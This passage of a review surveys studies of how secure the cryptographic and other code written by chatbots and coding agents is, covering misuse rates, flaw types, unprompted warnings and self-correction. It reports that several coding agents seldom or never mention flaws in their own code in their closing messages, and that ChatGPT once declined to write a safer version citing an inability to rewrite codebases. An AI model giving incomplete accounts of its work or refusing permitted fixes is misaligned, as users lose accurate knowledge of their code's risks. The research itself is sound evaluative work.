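CIPHER's rates depend on GPT-4o's verdicts. Manolov and colleagues checked 210 of the judged answers by hand, which is 1.3% of the 15,750 answers from all seven models. They report the share as 9.33%, which matches 210 out of the 2,250 answers from a single model. If all the audited answers came from one model, the audit can't support the claim that GPT-4o's errors affect every model about equally.

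The judge and the experts agreed 85.65% of the time, with a kappa of 0.772, which is too high if each verdict was simply "flawed" or "clean". They flagged flaws about equally often, so with only two possible verdicts they would agree by chance at least half the time, and kappa could be at most (0.8565 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.71. The audit must have scored something finer, probably individual types of flaw. It therefore doesn't directly measure how often the judge marks a clean answer as flawed, which the vulnerability rate depends on.

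The judge may have raised some false alarms. CIPHER's rules treat a missing security step as a flaw unless the request leaves that step to other code. But according to its instructions, the judge received only the answer's code and the list of flaws, so it would not have known which steps the request left to other code. Manolov and colleagues also wrote a secure reference solution for each task and planned to check that the judge found no flaws in these solutions, but they report no results.

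The best score went to Qwen2.5 Coder, a small model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The other two 7-billion models did much worse, so size alone can't be the reason. A likelier explanation is that CIPHER never runs the code, so incomplete programs can still score well, as StarCoder's did on SALLM. The judge found 88 hard-coded keys in Qwen's answers and 395 in Gemini's. A complete script with a demonstration at the end often contains a hard-coded key, but a bare function that takes the key as an input can't. It's therefore unclear from CIPHER's results whether Qwen wrote safer code or just less of it.

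Tests that run the code favour larger models, though not by much. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared the flagship and compact models of five families on tasks that check both function and security. Thirteen of the 22 comparisons showed no significant difference. In eight of the other nine, the compact model had the larger share of answers that worked but were insecure. In the ninth, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a smaller share than the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the models of known size was as small as Qwen2.5 Coder 7B.

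### Why the two studies disagree

The studies probably differ most in what they count as a flaw. Lu and colleagues checked for thirteen misuses, while CIPHER checked for 58, some of them arguable, such as keeping a password in memory longer than necessary. The flaw CIPHER's judge reported most often was encryption without protection against tampering. A Java program that uses CBC with a fresh random IV appears to break none of the Auckland rules, and one of the twelve tasks asks for CBC, but the equivalent Python program fails in CIPHER.

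The results also depend on the tasks and the programming language. Manolov and colleagues built every task around a mistake that a small edit could introduce, whereas GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes on several of the Auckland tasks. When Santos de Moura and colleagues tested how programs check the signature on a signed token, 73% of the working programs in Go were insecure, compared with 4% of those in Python. The insecure programs accepted more signing algorithms than they should have, and the usual Python library requires the programmer to name the algorithm before it will read a token.

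The two studies measured the effect of asking for secure code from different starting points. CIPHER's neutral wording already asks for production-ready code, which hints at security, while the bare Auckland task gives no such hint. The gap between their results also depends heavily on GPT-5.5. Llama's drop of 5.2 points is close to the 4.8 points that GPT-5.1 gained in CIPHER, so GPT-5.5 may respond better to a request for security than the other models do. Running GPT-5.5 on CIPHER would help settle this, but neither team did.

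Other tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the grading can change the result. The model passed 68% of the security tests in the *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) by Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports a study by Ilya Kabanov of GPT-5.5 and three other models on 200 tasks. Between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, but only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw the task was meant to provoke. The security company Checkmarx paid for that study but said it had no influence on the design. On the Auckland tasks, GPT-5.5's joint yield was 59.8%.

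### Models from late 2026

Newer models write safer code by default, but progress is uneven. Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models released between 2024 and August 2026 without giving them any instruction about security. For OpenAI's flagships, the share of answers that worked but were insecure fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to about 10% with GPT-5, then rose slightly to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 28%. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* also reports uneven gains, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring only two points higher than GPT-5.5 overall but 15 points higher in Python.

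The most recent figures come from Veracode (2026), which tested 18 models in October 2026 and reported an average pass rate of 62%, with a record 73% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the models passed 87.4% of the time in the test's weak cryptography category, practically the same as in July. That is much better than either cryptography study found, but it covers one broad category in a general test, and the requests again didn't mention security. Vonk also couldn't reconcile the 62% average with the averages by category (50.4%) and by language (52.9%). Part of the overall improvement since July may come from adding stronger models, because Veracode tested 11 models then and 18 in October.

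Evidence is limited on whether security hints help coding agents, which write and test code over many steps. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, cites a benchmark in which most of the agents' working solutions were insecure even when the request included hints about the vulnerability. One reason may be that agents reuse code they have seen. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models and found that Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code with the vulnerability intact. Neither result comes from asking a chatbot cryptography questions.

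No published test appears to have compared how late-2026 models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6-Sol answer the same cryptography questions with and without a request for secure code, so it is unknown how much asking helps with these models.

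## The kinds of errors chatbots make

A flaw rate combines different kinds of error. A chatbot may repeat a flaw from the question, swap it for something only slightly better, omit a protection nobody mentioned, fill in a secret the user was meant to replace, combine sound parts unsafely, call a function that doesn't exist, or answer differently the next time. The kind of error affects how useful a follow-up question is. Asking about one suspect line can expose a constant key, but it helps little when every line is fine on its own.

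### GPT-4 and Java's security libraries

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024) conducted an early survey of such errors in *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*. In September 2023 they gave GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, 48 programming tasks, three for each of 16 security functions from five libraries. They adapted 30 tasks from earlier studies of human programmers, based six on the libraries' documentation and wrote twelve from scratch. They left out any hint about secure coding to imitate ordinary developers, who often overlook it. Lu and colleagues later reused many of the tasks.

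GPT-4 answered each task 30 times, for a total of 1,440 attempts. The researchers counted programs that compiled as valid, then set aside those that didn't use the intended library. They checked the rest for misuse through their own review, plus the CryptoGuard scanner for the cryptography and connection libraries.

| Library | Attempts | Valid programs | Programs checked for misuse | Misuse rate |
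| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java cryptography | 810 | 740 | 732 | 62% |
| Java secure connections | 270 | 205 | 148 | 85% |
| Google OAuth (sign-in and permissions) | 180 | 58 | 47 | 100% |
| Android fingerprint login | 90 | 31 | 9 | 100% |
| Android app integrity | 90 | 23 | 0 | |

About 68% of the checked programs contained a misuse, and for 23 tasks every checked program did. The counts for each task add up to roughly 300 programs, or about one attempt in five, that compiled, used the intended library and had no detected misuse. First answers did no better, with only eight of 48 passing all three checks.

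The programs contained 20 types of misuse: ten in cryptography, three in secure connections, six in OAuth and one in fingerprint login. Constant or predictable keys were the most common, appearing in 198 programs, followed by hard-coded passwords (92) and ECB mode (86).

On the 36 cryptography and connection tasks that both studies used, GPT-4's misuse rate was about 66% and GPT-5.5's was 36.6%, though different people did the grading. GPT-4 chose keys that were too short in more than half of its digital-signature programs, while GPT-5.5 had no detected misuse in that category. GPT-5.5 still did badly on key derivation, key storage and opening a secure connection, which GPT-4 had also failed nearly every time.

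### Copied flaws and half-steps

Firouzi and Ghafari found that GPT-3.5 usually copied flaws from the Stack Overflow questions into its answers. When it copied a hard-coded key, for example, anyone who obtained the program could still decrypt the data. A request can also ask for something insecure, as with CIPHER's suggestion to disable certificate validation, but that wording lowered the flaw rates of three of the four commercial models.

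A partial fix is harder to notice, because the user sees the chatbot name a flaw and fix it. In one answer ChatGPT rejected DES and proposed 3DES with a 192-bit key. 3DES runs DES three times, which solves DES's short-key problem, but it still works on 64-bit blocks. After a few tens of gigabytes are encrypted under one key, equal ciphertext blocks are likely to occur by chance, and each match reveals something about the plaintext. This matters for a busy server, though hardly for a short message, and a programmer already replacing the cipher could have moved to AES with the same effort. Replacing ECB with CBC is a similar partial fix.

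Outdated choices also turn up in real conversations. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) analysed 82,843 ChatGPT conversations that contained code and took place between April 2023 and May 2024. Of the 264 conversations with code that used hash functions, 54 broke at least one of the researchers' rules, mostly by using MD5. The true rate of insecure code may be lower, because pattern-matching rules can't always distinguish the use of MD5 for security from other uses, such as finding duplicate files.

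### Protections nobody mentioned

Three of Mousavi and colleagues' tasks asked for a program that opens a secure connection to a server. GPT-4 wrote 76 valid programs that used the intended part of the library, and none checked that the server's certificate carried the right name. Without that check, an attacker with a genuine certificate for another site could pose as the server and read the traffic. Java doesn't perform the check on a plain secure socket unless the programmer turns it on, so the shortest program that connects omits it. Two of the three requests asked for "secure communication", but none mentioned the name check.

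Missing tamper protection, the flaw CIPHER's judge reported most often, is the same kind of error. Another example from the real conversations involves deserialization, in which a program rebuilds its internal objects from stored or received data. If the data come from an attacker, careless deserialization can let the attacker run code. Khanmohammadi and colleagues inspected 30 cases in Java and found no security checks in any. A program that reads only its own files is at much less risk.

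The number of omissions counted also depends on how strict the grader is. None of GPT-4's OAuth programs included the random `state` value that ties Google's reply to the user session that requested it. The OAuth guidelines recommend this value, and omitting it exposes users to forged requests. The researchers also counted storing the application secret in a local file as a misuse, though many developers would regard this as normal.

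### Placeholder secrets

A keystore is an encrypted, password-protected file for keys and other credentials. All 59 programs that GPT-4 wrote to store something in a keystore had the password in the source code, in one case as `MySecretPassword`. Anyone who gets both the program and the file can open the keystore.

The program needed a password to run, and the user was presumably meant to change it. But `MySecretPassword` works as written, so it can go into production without anyone noticing, whereas a value like `insert_your_key` usually makes the program fail until the user replaces it. This danger remains even when the chatbot tells the user to substitute their own secret, as ChatGPT did in the 2024 study.

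Placeholder credentials seem to be far more common than real ones in chatbot conversations. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found text that looked like an API key or other credential in 1,380 conversations in their collection, but many of the strings were placeholders the model had inserted. After a classifier removed those, 209 conversations remained, and manual inspection confirmed real secrets in 111. That suggests about ten conversations with only placeholders for each one with a real secret, though the estimate is rough because the researchers trained and tested the classifier on artificial examples.

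### Encryption code in Rust

*An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (Elsayed, Fulton and Yang, 2026) provides the clearest example of sound parts combined unsafely. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek Coder for encryption programs in Rust, a language with an unusually strict compiler. Half of the requests specified AES in GCM mode and half ChaCha20-Poly1305. Both methods detect tampering and need a fresh nonce for every message. The researchers worded each request four ways and collected ten programs for each combination of model, method and wording, 240 in all.

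Only 56 programs (23.3%) compiled. GPT-4o and DeepSeek succeeded only with AES, while 15 of Gemini's 18 successes were with ChaCha20-Poly1305. The wording also seemed to matter:

- A bare request gave a compile rate of 35%.
- A list of security dos and don'ts gave 28.3%.
- A list of general requirements, including that the code be secure and compile, gave 23.3%.
- A request to answer three security questions before writing the code gave 6.7%.

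These differences are less certain than 240 programs would suggest. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the ten programs for each combination may be nearly identical. DeepSeek's results fit this pattern, since it succeeded in all 20 attempts at two wordings of the AES request and in none of its other attempts. Each wording was tested on only six combinations of model and cipher, so a few lucky or unlucky combinations could produce much of the difference between wordings.

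#### Sound parts, unsafe combination

Gemini wrote one of the compiled programs after being asked for the cipher's most critical security requirement, which is that a nonce must never repeat under the same key. The program correctly generated a nonce with a secure random source, but then used it to encrypt twice. Reusing a nonce can let someone who sees both ciphertexts work out how the messages are related and possibly forge new ones.

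The call that created the nonce and the calls that used it were all correct, so a reviewer who asked whether the nonce was random enough would be told, accurately, that it was. The shared key in the 2024 study, which came from joining a username and password without a separator, is the same kind of error. To find either error, a reviewer has to follow a value through the program.

#### What the analysers found

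Elsayed and colleagues wrote their own analyser to find cryptographic mistakes in Rust, and it flagged 32 of the 56 compiled programs. They rated only two of the findings critical, the repeated nonce and a key written into the source code. The key, "an example very very secret key.", has the 32 characters the cipher needs and was the sample key in older documentation for the library.

All 32 flagged programs mishandled errors. A Rust function that can fail returns a result that the program should check, but `unwrap` skips the check and stops the program if there was an error. Decryption should fail when a message has been altered, so an outsider could shut down a server that uses `unwrap` on decryption by sending it a damaged message. This hardly matters in a short demonstration program. The figure of 57% flawed therefore sounds worse than it is, and 3.6% had a critical flaw.

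That low share is not directly comparable with the rates in the Java and Python studies. Every request named a cipher that detects tampering, which ruled out two of the most common flaws, ECB and missing tamper protection. Also, the three-quarters of programs that didn't compile were never checked for security.

CodeQL missed both critical flaws and all 32 cases of poor error handling. It raised two alerts, both false, about a list of zeros that the program overwrote with random bytes on the next line. Two critical flaws are too few to estimate how often CodeQL misses such flaws, but the result fits its poor results in other tests. The researchers' own analyser also missed some flaws, catching 14 of 18 faulty examples that they translated from Java, so the compiled programs may contain flaws that neither tool found.

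### Invented functions and packages

Elsayed and colleagues attribute 41.3% of the 184 compile failures to calls to functions that don't exist. More than half of those came from the prompt wording that asked security questions first. They suggest that reasoning about principles leads a model to invent plausible code instead of recalling code that works. This is a guess, and the result could be explained equally well by longer answers having more places to go wrong.

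The study's count of invented functions is probably too high. Its main example, `generate_nonce()`, is a real function. One of the study's prompts tells the model to use it, and the compiled program with the repeated nonce calls it successfully. A Rust program must import the group of functions that `generate_nonce()` belongs to, or the compiler reports that there is no such function. Some of the functions counted as invented were probably real ones that the program had not imported.

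Either way, the program doesn't compile, so the user finds out at once. Coding agents that compile their own work can often repair such errors before the user sees them. Errors are harder to detect when the chatbot calls a real function but chooses the wrong one or passes it the wrong values. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which Zhuo and colleagues labelled 3,892 misuses at the function level and 2,560 at the parameter level.

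Invented packages are more dangerous. Programmers install packages, bundles of ready-made code, from public repositories where anyone can publish. If an attacker publishes malicious code under a name that chatbots tend to invent, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs. Khanmohammadi and colleagues found that ChatGPT had invented 285 of the 1,984 Python modules (14.4%) and 21 of the 606 JavaScript packages (3.5%) in its answers. Most of the invented Python names appeared only once, which makes them poor targets for attackers, but 75 appeared repeatedly.

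The same team put some of the original requests to five newer models, including OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. The share of invented packages fell to 11.7% in Python (47 of 403) but rose to 6.5% in JavaScript (21 of 325), which only partly supports the team's conclusion that newer models invent fewer packages. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable, because the newer models answered only requests that had originally led to vulnerable code.

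### Different answers to the same question

Chatbots normally choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same question can get a sound answer and then an unsound one. In the 2024 study, ChatGPT recommended first GCM and later CBC for the chat application. That is a single case, but Mousavi and colleagues' repeated tries show how common such inconsistency is. In one task, they asked GPT-4 simply for a program that verifies a server's name. Of the 18 programs that used the intended part of the library, 11 had no detected misuse and seven failed to check the name properly, which could let an impostor pose as the server.

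Of the 45 tasks with programs to check, 21 had a mixture of sound and flawed programs, 23 had only flawed ones and one had only sound ones. Asking again could therefore have produced a better program in about half the tasks, provided the user could recognise it. In the 23 tasks with only flawed programs, 30 tries produced none free of misuse.

### Why the errors arise

Mousavi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 reproduces the habits of the public code it learned from. All 20 types of misuse are common in real software, and the 62% misuse rate in Java cryptography is close to the 64% from an earlier study of Java projects on GitHub. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because 62% is the share of programs with at least one misuse, while 64% comes from the average number of misused calls per project. More importantly, none of these studies changed a model's training data and measured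 the effect, and the researchers call the underlying reasons uncertain.

Some details do fit the explanation well. Most of GPT-4's valid fingerprint programs used an interface that Google had deprecated in 2018, three years before the model's training data ended. GPT-4 could have learned about the replacement, but public code still contained plenty of the old version. (Google replaced the app-integrity service only in 2023, so GPT-4 could not have known about that change.) GPT-4 also seems to have copied the sample key from the Rust documentation. In some answers, it used MD5 in the code but recommended SHA-256 in the text, which suggests that it made the outdated choice more out of habit than because it didn't know a better option.

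Library design is another likely cause, with slightly more direct evidence. Java's default mode for AES is ECB, and 86 of GPT-4's 89 checked programs for ordinary symmetric encryption used it. Santos de Moura and colleagues found a gap between Go and Python in token checking, which also suggests that library design matters, although the models' training data for the two languages differs too.

Lu and colleagues attribute the misuses to requirements the request never stated. Their experiment partly tests this explanation. The task stayed the same, but GPT-5.5's misuse rate fell sharply with either the general security instruction or the notes on known misuses.

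The explanation works less well for other models. Llama 3.3 70B still made many of the listed mistakes when given the notes, and CIPHER's detailed secure wording barely lowered the average flaw rate. The explanation also can't account for errors in tasks that asked only for the protection itself. All 27 of the GPT-4 programs checked for validating a server's certificate were flawed, most because they accepted any certificate. That 100% is inflated, since the study excluded programs that didn't write their own check, and some of those may have relied on Java's built-in check, which is sound. Even so, the requirement was stated in these tasks. Programmers commonly silence connection errors with code that accepts every certificate, so copying from public code is a better explanation here.

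Manolov and colleagues' explanation is that models fix only the mistake a request names. CIPHER's overall rates can't test this, because they would also barely change if a model ignored the security wording. A direct test would compare how often the named flaw and the unnamed ones appear under each wording. CIPHER allows this comparison because it records the flaw each task targets separately from any others.

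The Rust study may include a very literal case of models attending only to the stated constraint. In the security wording of the prompt, the models were told not to use `unwrap` and to handle errors properly. Seventeen programs compiled under that wording, none of them from DeepSeek. All 20 of DeepSeek's compiled programs handled errors acceptably, but only four of the other models' 36 did, so at least 13 of the 17 must have contained the error-handling flaw. The analyser also counts `expect`, which stops the program in the same way as `unwrap` but prints a message chosen by the programmer. Some models may have avoided `unwrap` and used `expect` instead. The totals alone can't confirm this, because the models may have ignored the instruction and used `unwrap` anyway.

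## Whether chatbots point out a flaw the user did not ask about

A Python programmer asked on Stack Overflow why stray characters kept turning up in a file. The script read a list of web addresses, one per line, fetched each page and saved the address it ended up at. Every saved address ended in `%0A`, a harmless line break that Python keeps when it reads a line. But the line of code that fetched each page contained `verify=False`, which switches off certificate checking, so the script would accept a page from a server impersonating the real site.

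In *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all explained the stray characters correctly and suggested removing the line break with `strip()`, but none mentioned the certificates.

This programmer had a working script and no reason to suspect a security problem, so was unlikely to ask even a general follow-up question about security. GPT-3.5 likewise usually repeated the flaws in the encryption questions. Programmers who use AI assistants also tend to overrate the security of their code, so many users will learn of a flaw only if the chatbot points it out.

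### Three hundred questions with flawed code

To measure how often that happens, Sajadi and colleagues needed questions that contained insecure code but didn't mention security. They started with the 4.89 million Stack Overflow questions from March 2015 to March 2024 that were about Python or JavaScript and had an accepted answer. They dropped any that used security-related words or had no code, then ran CodeQL on the rest. It flagged 4,935 questions, from which they drew two sets of 150.

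In the first set, at least one person replying on Stack Overflow had pointed out the security problem. The models had probably seen these questions and warnings in training, so this set was close to a best case. In the second set, nobody had mentioned security in the answers or comments. The researchers also rewrote the code in this set to stop the models from relying on code they remembered from training. They used a tool that renames variables, adds lines that do nothing and rearranges loops, without changing what the program does.

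Each model answered every question once, and three of the researchers read all 900 answers. The table shows how many answers warned about the flaw.

| Model | Flaw pointed out on Stack Overflow | Flaw not pointed out, code rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60 of 150 (40%) | 25 of 150 (16.7%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 42 of 150 (28%) | 19 of 150 (12.7%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 33 of 150 (22%) | 18 of 150 (12%) |

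Asking all three chatbots would have helped only a little. Judging by the overlap in their warnings, at least one chatbot gave a warning on 71 questions in the first set and 34 in the second. None gave a warning on the other 195 of the 300 questions.

Sajadi and colleagues plausibly suggest that the models did better on the first set because they had met those questions in training, but the sets differ in other ways too. Human readers had noticed the flaws in the first set, so those flaws may have been easier to spot. The rewriting may also have removed clues, since a variable called `password` makes a problem easier to notice than one called `VAR_0`. Testing the models on the same questions before and after rewriting would have separated these explanations. A programmer's own code is new to the model but has ordinary variable names, so the rate in real use may lie between the rates in the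 two columns.

All 300 questions contained code that CodeQL had flagged, so the experiment can't measure how often the models warn about code with no security flaw.

### Which flaws the models noticed

The models were best at noticing exposed secrets. On average they warned about 31.4% of cases where a program wrote sensitive data to a log file and 29.6% of those with a hard-coded key or password. They warned about 24.2% of cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another user's browser. The rate was 14.1% for debugging features left switched on and 11.1% for code that an attacker could overload. Path traversal, in which user input leads the program to a file outside the intended folder, was among several rarer flaws that the models caught at most once.

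A hard-coded password is visible on a single line, while finding a path traversal requires tracing user input through the program. That may explain part of the pattern, but `verify=False` is also visible on a single line, and none of the three models pointed it out.

The two sets differed most on log files. The models warned about sensitive data in logs in 37% of their answers in the first set, but in only one of 18 in the second. For hard-coded secrets the rates were nearly the same, 30% and 29%. Renaming the variables fits these results better as an explanation than the models mainly recalling Stack Overflow discussions, which should have lowered both rates. A line that logs `VAR_0` no longer shows that it is logging a password, but a key written out in the code still looks like a key. This is weak evidence, because the second set had only six questions with sensitive data in logs and seven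 with hard-coded secrets.

### What the warnings contained

When the models did warn about a flaw, they explained more than people on Stack Overflow had. The cause of the flaw appeared in 82% of human warnings, compared with 91% of Claude 3's and 95% of GPT-4's and Llama 3's. Llama 3 included a fix in nearly 90% of its warnings. GPT-4 was the most likely to describe how an attacker could exploit the flaw, which the other models and the human warnings often left out. Many of the human warnings were short comments, such as one telling the asker to read up on SQL injection.

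In one question, a JavaScript program took text from the page's address and passed it to `eval`, which runs text as code. A commenter had replied, "You have a pretty nasty XSS [cross-site scripting] vulnerability here." All three models raised the problem, but Claude 3 only discouraged `eval` in general terms, citing security and performance. Llama 3 and GPT-4 recommended storing the values in an ordinary object instead, and GPT-4 also explained that an attacker might control the text.

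Some of the warnings were easy to miss. In an answer about a database query, GPT-4 gave safe code with a note that it used prepared statements, a good practice for preventing SQL injection. A prepared statement keeps user input separate from the database command. A programmer who pastes in that code is safe, but may not realise that the original was open to attack, or that the same mistake needs fixing elsewhere in the program.

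This comparison covers only the content of the warnings. It can't show whether humans or chatbots warn more often, because the researchers chose the first set for code that people had warned about and the second for code that nobody had warned about.

### Warnings in shared conversations

Before the experiment, Sajadi and colleagues examined DevGPT, a collection of 3,794 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared on GitHub and the discussion site Hacker News by October 2023. A keyword search and a manual check left 102 technical conversations that discussed security. ChatGPT raised the subject first in 69 of them, and the user did in the other 33.

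Users took up ChatGPT's remark in 14 of the 69 conversations. In one of these, ChatGPT recommended prepared statements and the user asked it to rewrite the code with them. In another 49, the user carried on without mentioning the remark, and the other six conversations ended after it.

The figure of 69 out of 102 overstates how forthcoming ChatGPT was, because the researchers had selected conversations that mention security. The 69 are less than 2% of the whole collection, and nobody counted how many of the other conversations contained code with flaws that went unmentioned. Only ten of the 102 were mainly about solving a programming problem, like the question about stray characters, and nearly half were general technical discussions.

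The figure of 14 out of 69 may also make users look more careless than they were. Only 24 of ChatGPT's remarks included any detail about how to implement the advice. Others were as vague as "always keep the user's privacy and security in mind", which gives the user little to act on. The study reports 42 of these vague remarks in one place and 49 in another, and neither number brings the total to 69. It doesn't break down users' responses by type of remark, so it is unclear how many ignored a specific warning.

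Users also seem to raise security rarely themselves. Khanmohammadi and colleagues examined 1,214 English-language ChatGPT conversations containing code that a scanner had flagged, and found only six follow-up messages about secure coding. An automatic classifier sorted the messages, so the count is approximate, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. They also read the English conversations in which ChatGPT had invented a software module. No user suspected that the module didn't exist, and most kept asking about the resulting errors.

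Users who know about security don't always ask about it. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) watched 15 professional developers complete security-relevant tasks with an AI assistant. None put a security requirement in their first prompt, even those who had just described the relevant risk in an interview.

### Adding a phrase or a scanner's report

Sajadi and colleagues also tested two ways of prompting more warnings. In one, they added short phrases to the end of 50 questions, 25 from each set, that had drawn no warning from any model. The most effective phrase was "Address security vulnerabilities". With it, GPT-4 warned about the flaw in 19 of the 25 questions from the first set but only 6 of the 25 from the second.

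The researchers don't report asking the unchanged questions again, so a few of these warnings might have appeared on a second try. But they set the temperature close to zero, which makes large differences between tries unlikely. They also chose the phrase because it worked best and don't report testing it on new questions, so the result may slightly overstate its effect. Using the phrase requires no expertise, but the user still has to think of security before sending the question.

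The second method was to run CodeQL on the user's code and add its description of the flaw to the question. GPT-4 then addressed the flaw in 24 of the 25 questions from the first set and 20 of the 25 from the second. The added description works much like a pointed follow-up from a knowledgeable user. The researchers built a prototype command-line tool that automates this method.

The 44 out of 50 result applies only to flaws that CodeQL can find, because the questions were selected using CodeQL. If CodeQL found a third of the flaws in a programmer's code, about its rate in Firouzi and Ghafari's test, and GPT-4 told the user about 88% of those, the user would hear about roughly 30% of all the flaws this way.

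In four of the 50 answers, the scanner's report also led GPT-4 to address the security problem without answering the question. One user had asked how to stop a program from making several database entries for the same person, but the answer gave advice only about logging and handling credentials.

### Newer models

The 300-question test used three models that are now several generations old, and no one appears to have repeated it with models from 2026. Two later studies cover related situations.

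Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on infrastructure as code (IaC), scripts that set up servers and other systems. They wrote 89 requests that steered the model toward an insecure choice, for example by asking for passwords to be protected with SHA-1. Only 7% of the scripts were secure. GPT-4o gave a flawed script without a warning in 75% of cases, and Gemini did so in 56%. Asking explicitly for secure code lowered these figures to 44% and 34%.

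In one example from the same study, a user asked for a script with a default administrator account and the password `admin@123`, among other bad choices. ChatGPT wrote it without any warning, and gave none when the user asked it to explain the code. It pointed out most of the problems only when the user asked directly about security.

The models could often recognise such flaws when asked to look for them. GPT-4o found the problem in 80% of 169 flawed Stack Overflow snippets when asked to analyse their security, and Gemini found it in 71%. In complete scripts from GitHub, GPT-4o found only 42% of the flaws and Gemini 51%.

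The most recent evidence comes from coding agents. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to fill the gap. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The agents copied flaws from that code, and all five did worse when it was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working solutions without the known flaw fell from 91% to 42%, and the average drop was 35.4 percentage points.

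The agents rarely told the user about flaws in the code they had written. When its code contained a flaw, Claude Opus 5.5 warned about it in its closing message in 11.8% of cases, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open model GLM 5.3 never did. When the researchers asked three of the agents whether the code they had just written contained any bugs, Opus 5.5 named the flaw in 64% of cases, GLM 5.3 in 70% and GPT-6 Astra in 76%.

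These warning rates are not comparable with the 12% to 40% on the Stack Overflow questions. An agent that notices a flaw while writing code will usually avoid it, so the remaining flaws are mostly ones it failed to notice or chose to copy, whereas a chatbot answering a question about someone else's code can notice a flaw and still leave it in place. Sun and colleagues counted only warnings about the flaw in the new code. No one has measured how often current agents tell users about flaws that were already in the project, which would be closer to the `verify=False` case.

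## Asking the chatbot to check and correct its own answer

When Sun and colleagues asked coding agents whether the code the agents had written contained any bugs, the agents often named flaws they had not mentioned before. A chatbot user can ask a similar general follow-up question, but the chatbot may also rewrite code that was correct.

### When another round helps

Suppose that a share s of a chatbot's programs is secure and the user asks for a check of every program. The chatbot repairs a share r of the flawed programs and breaks a share q of the sound ones. The secure share is then

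s + (1 − s)r − sq,

so the round helps only if (1 − s)r exceeds sq. With s = 0.7 and r = 0.5, the repairs add 15 percentage points. The round does harm if the chatbot breaks more than 0.15 / 0.7, or 21.4%, of the sound programs.

This break-even value falls quickly as the first answers get better. The table assumes that the chatbot repairs half of the flawed programs.

| Secure programs before the check | Sound programs the chatbot can break before the round does harm |
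| --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 21.4% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |

A chatbot that breaks 5% of sound programs would improve a collection in which 70% of the programs are secure, barely change one in which 90% are, and worsen one in which 95% are.

Early rounds gain the most because each round leaves fewer flawed programs to repair and more sound ones to break. If r stays at 0.5 and q at 0.05, the secure share rises by the same formula from 70% to 81.5% after one round, 86.7% after two and 89.0% after three. It can never pass r / (r + q), or about 91%. In practice r probably falls too, because the flaws that survive a round tend to be difficult.

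The starting programs also limit what a study can find. The first round can't produce a regression if all the programs are flawed, or a repair if they are all sound. Firouzi and Ghafari measured the gain from pointing at the exact line only on flawed answers, so their result doesn't account for regressions the same follow-up might cause in sound ones.

### Twenty-one programs and a knowledgeable questioner

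Khoury, Avila and colleagues (2023), in *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?*, ran one of the earliest tests of follow-up. They asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, for 21 small programs in five languages, each chosen because it is easy to write with a particular security flaw. ChatGPT avoided the flaw in five of them on the first attempt. After further messages, it corrected seven of the other 16 (44%).

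Those further messages were much more specific than a request to check the code. When a flaw was evident, the researchers built an input that triggered it, told ChatGPT that the code behaved unexpectedly on that input, and asked why. In other cases, they asked about a particular weakness. Then they asked for a more secure version.

Broad questions were much less effective than specific ones at getting ChatGPT to identify vulnerabilities. When the researchers asked "Is this program secure?" about a program that processed a zip file supplied by a user, ChatGPT answered that it was. When they asked about two known attacks that use zip files, it answered that the program could be vulnerable to both and suggested effective improvements. A broad question about a program that rebuilds Java objects from network data drew some valid warnings, but ChatGPT didn't mention deserialization attacks until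 the researchers named them. It then explained the danger clearly but declined to write the safer version, saying it couldn't rewrite entire codebases.

ChatGPT recognised that a file server it had written let users reach files outside the shared folder, and it correctly explained how to secure it, but the two checks it added were easy to bypass. It did better with a program that stored passwords as plain text. When asked whether the code followed best practices, it said no and switched to bcrypt, a slow, salted password hash. The new version apparently still allowed SQL injection, but Khoury and colleagues counted it as corrected because they graded each program only for its intended flaw.

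In one exchange, ChatGPT wrote a sound program for removing backslashes from text, but when the researchers asked about a particular attack, it wrongly replied that the program was vulnerable. The researchers requested corrected versions only of flawed programs, so the study can't show how often ChatGPT would have damaged sound ones.

### Three rounds with a scanner's hints

Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025), in *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, measured both repairs and regressions. They gave five open models 1,404 programming requests in eight languages and graded the answers with the Insecure Code Detector, a set of static analysis rules. Each model then revised all its programs three times. Each revision request included the task, the model's earlier attempts, the types of flaw the detector had found, and short hints about them.

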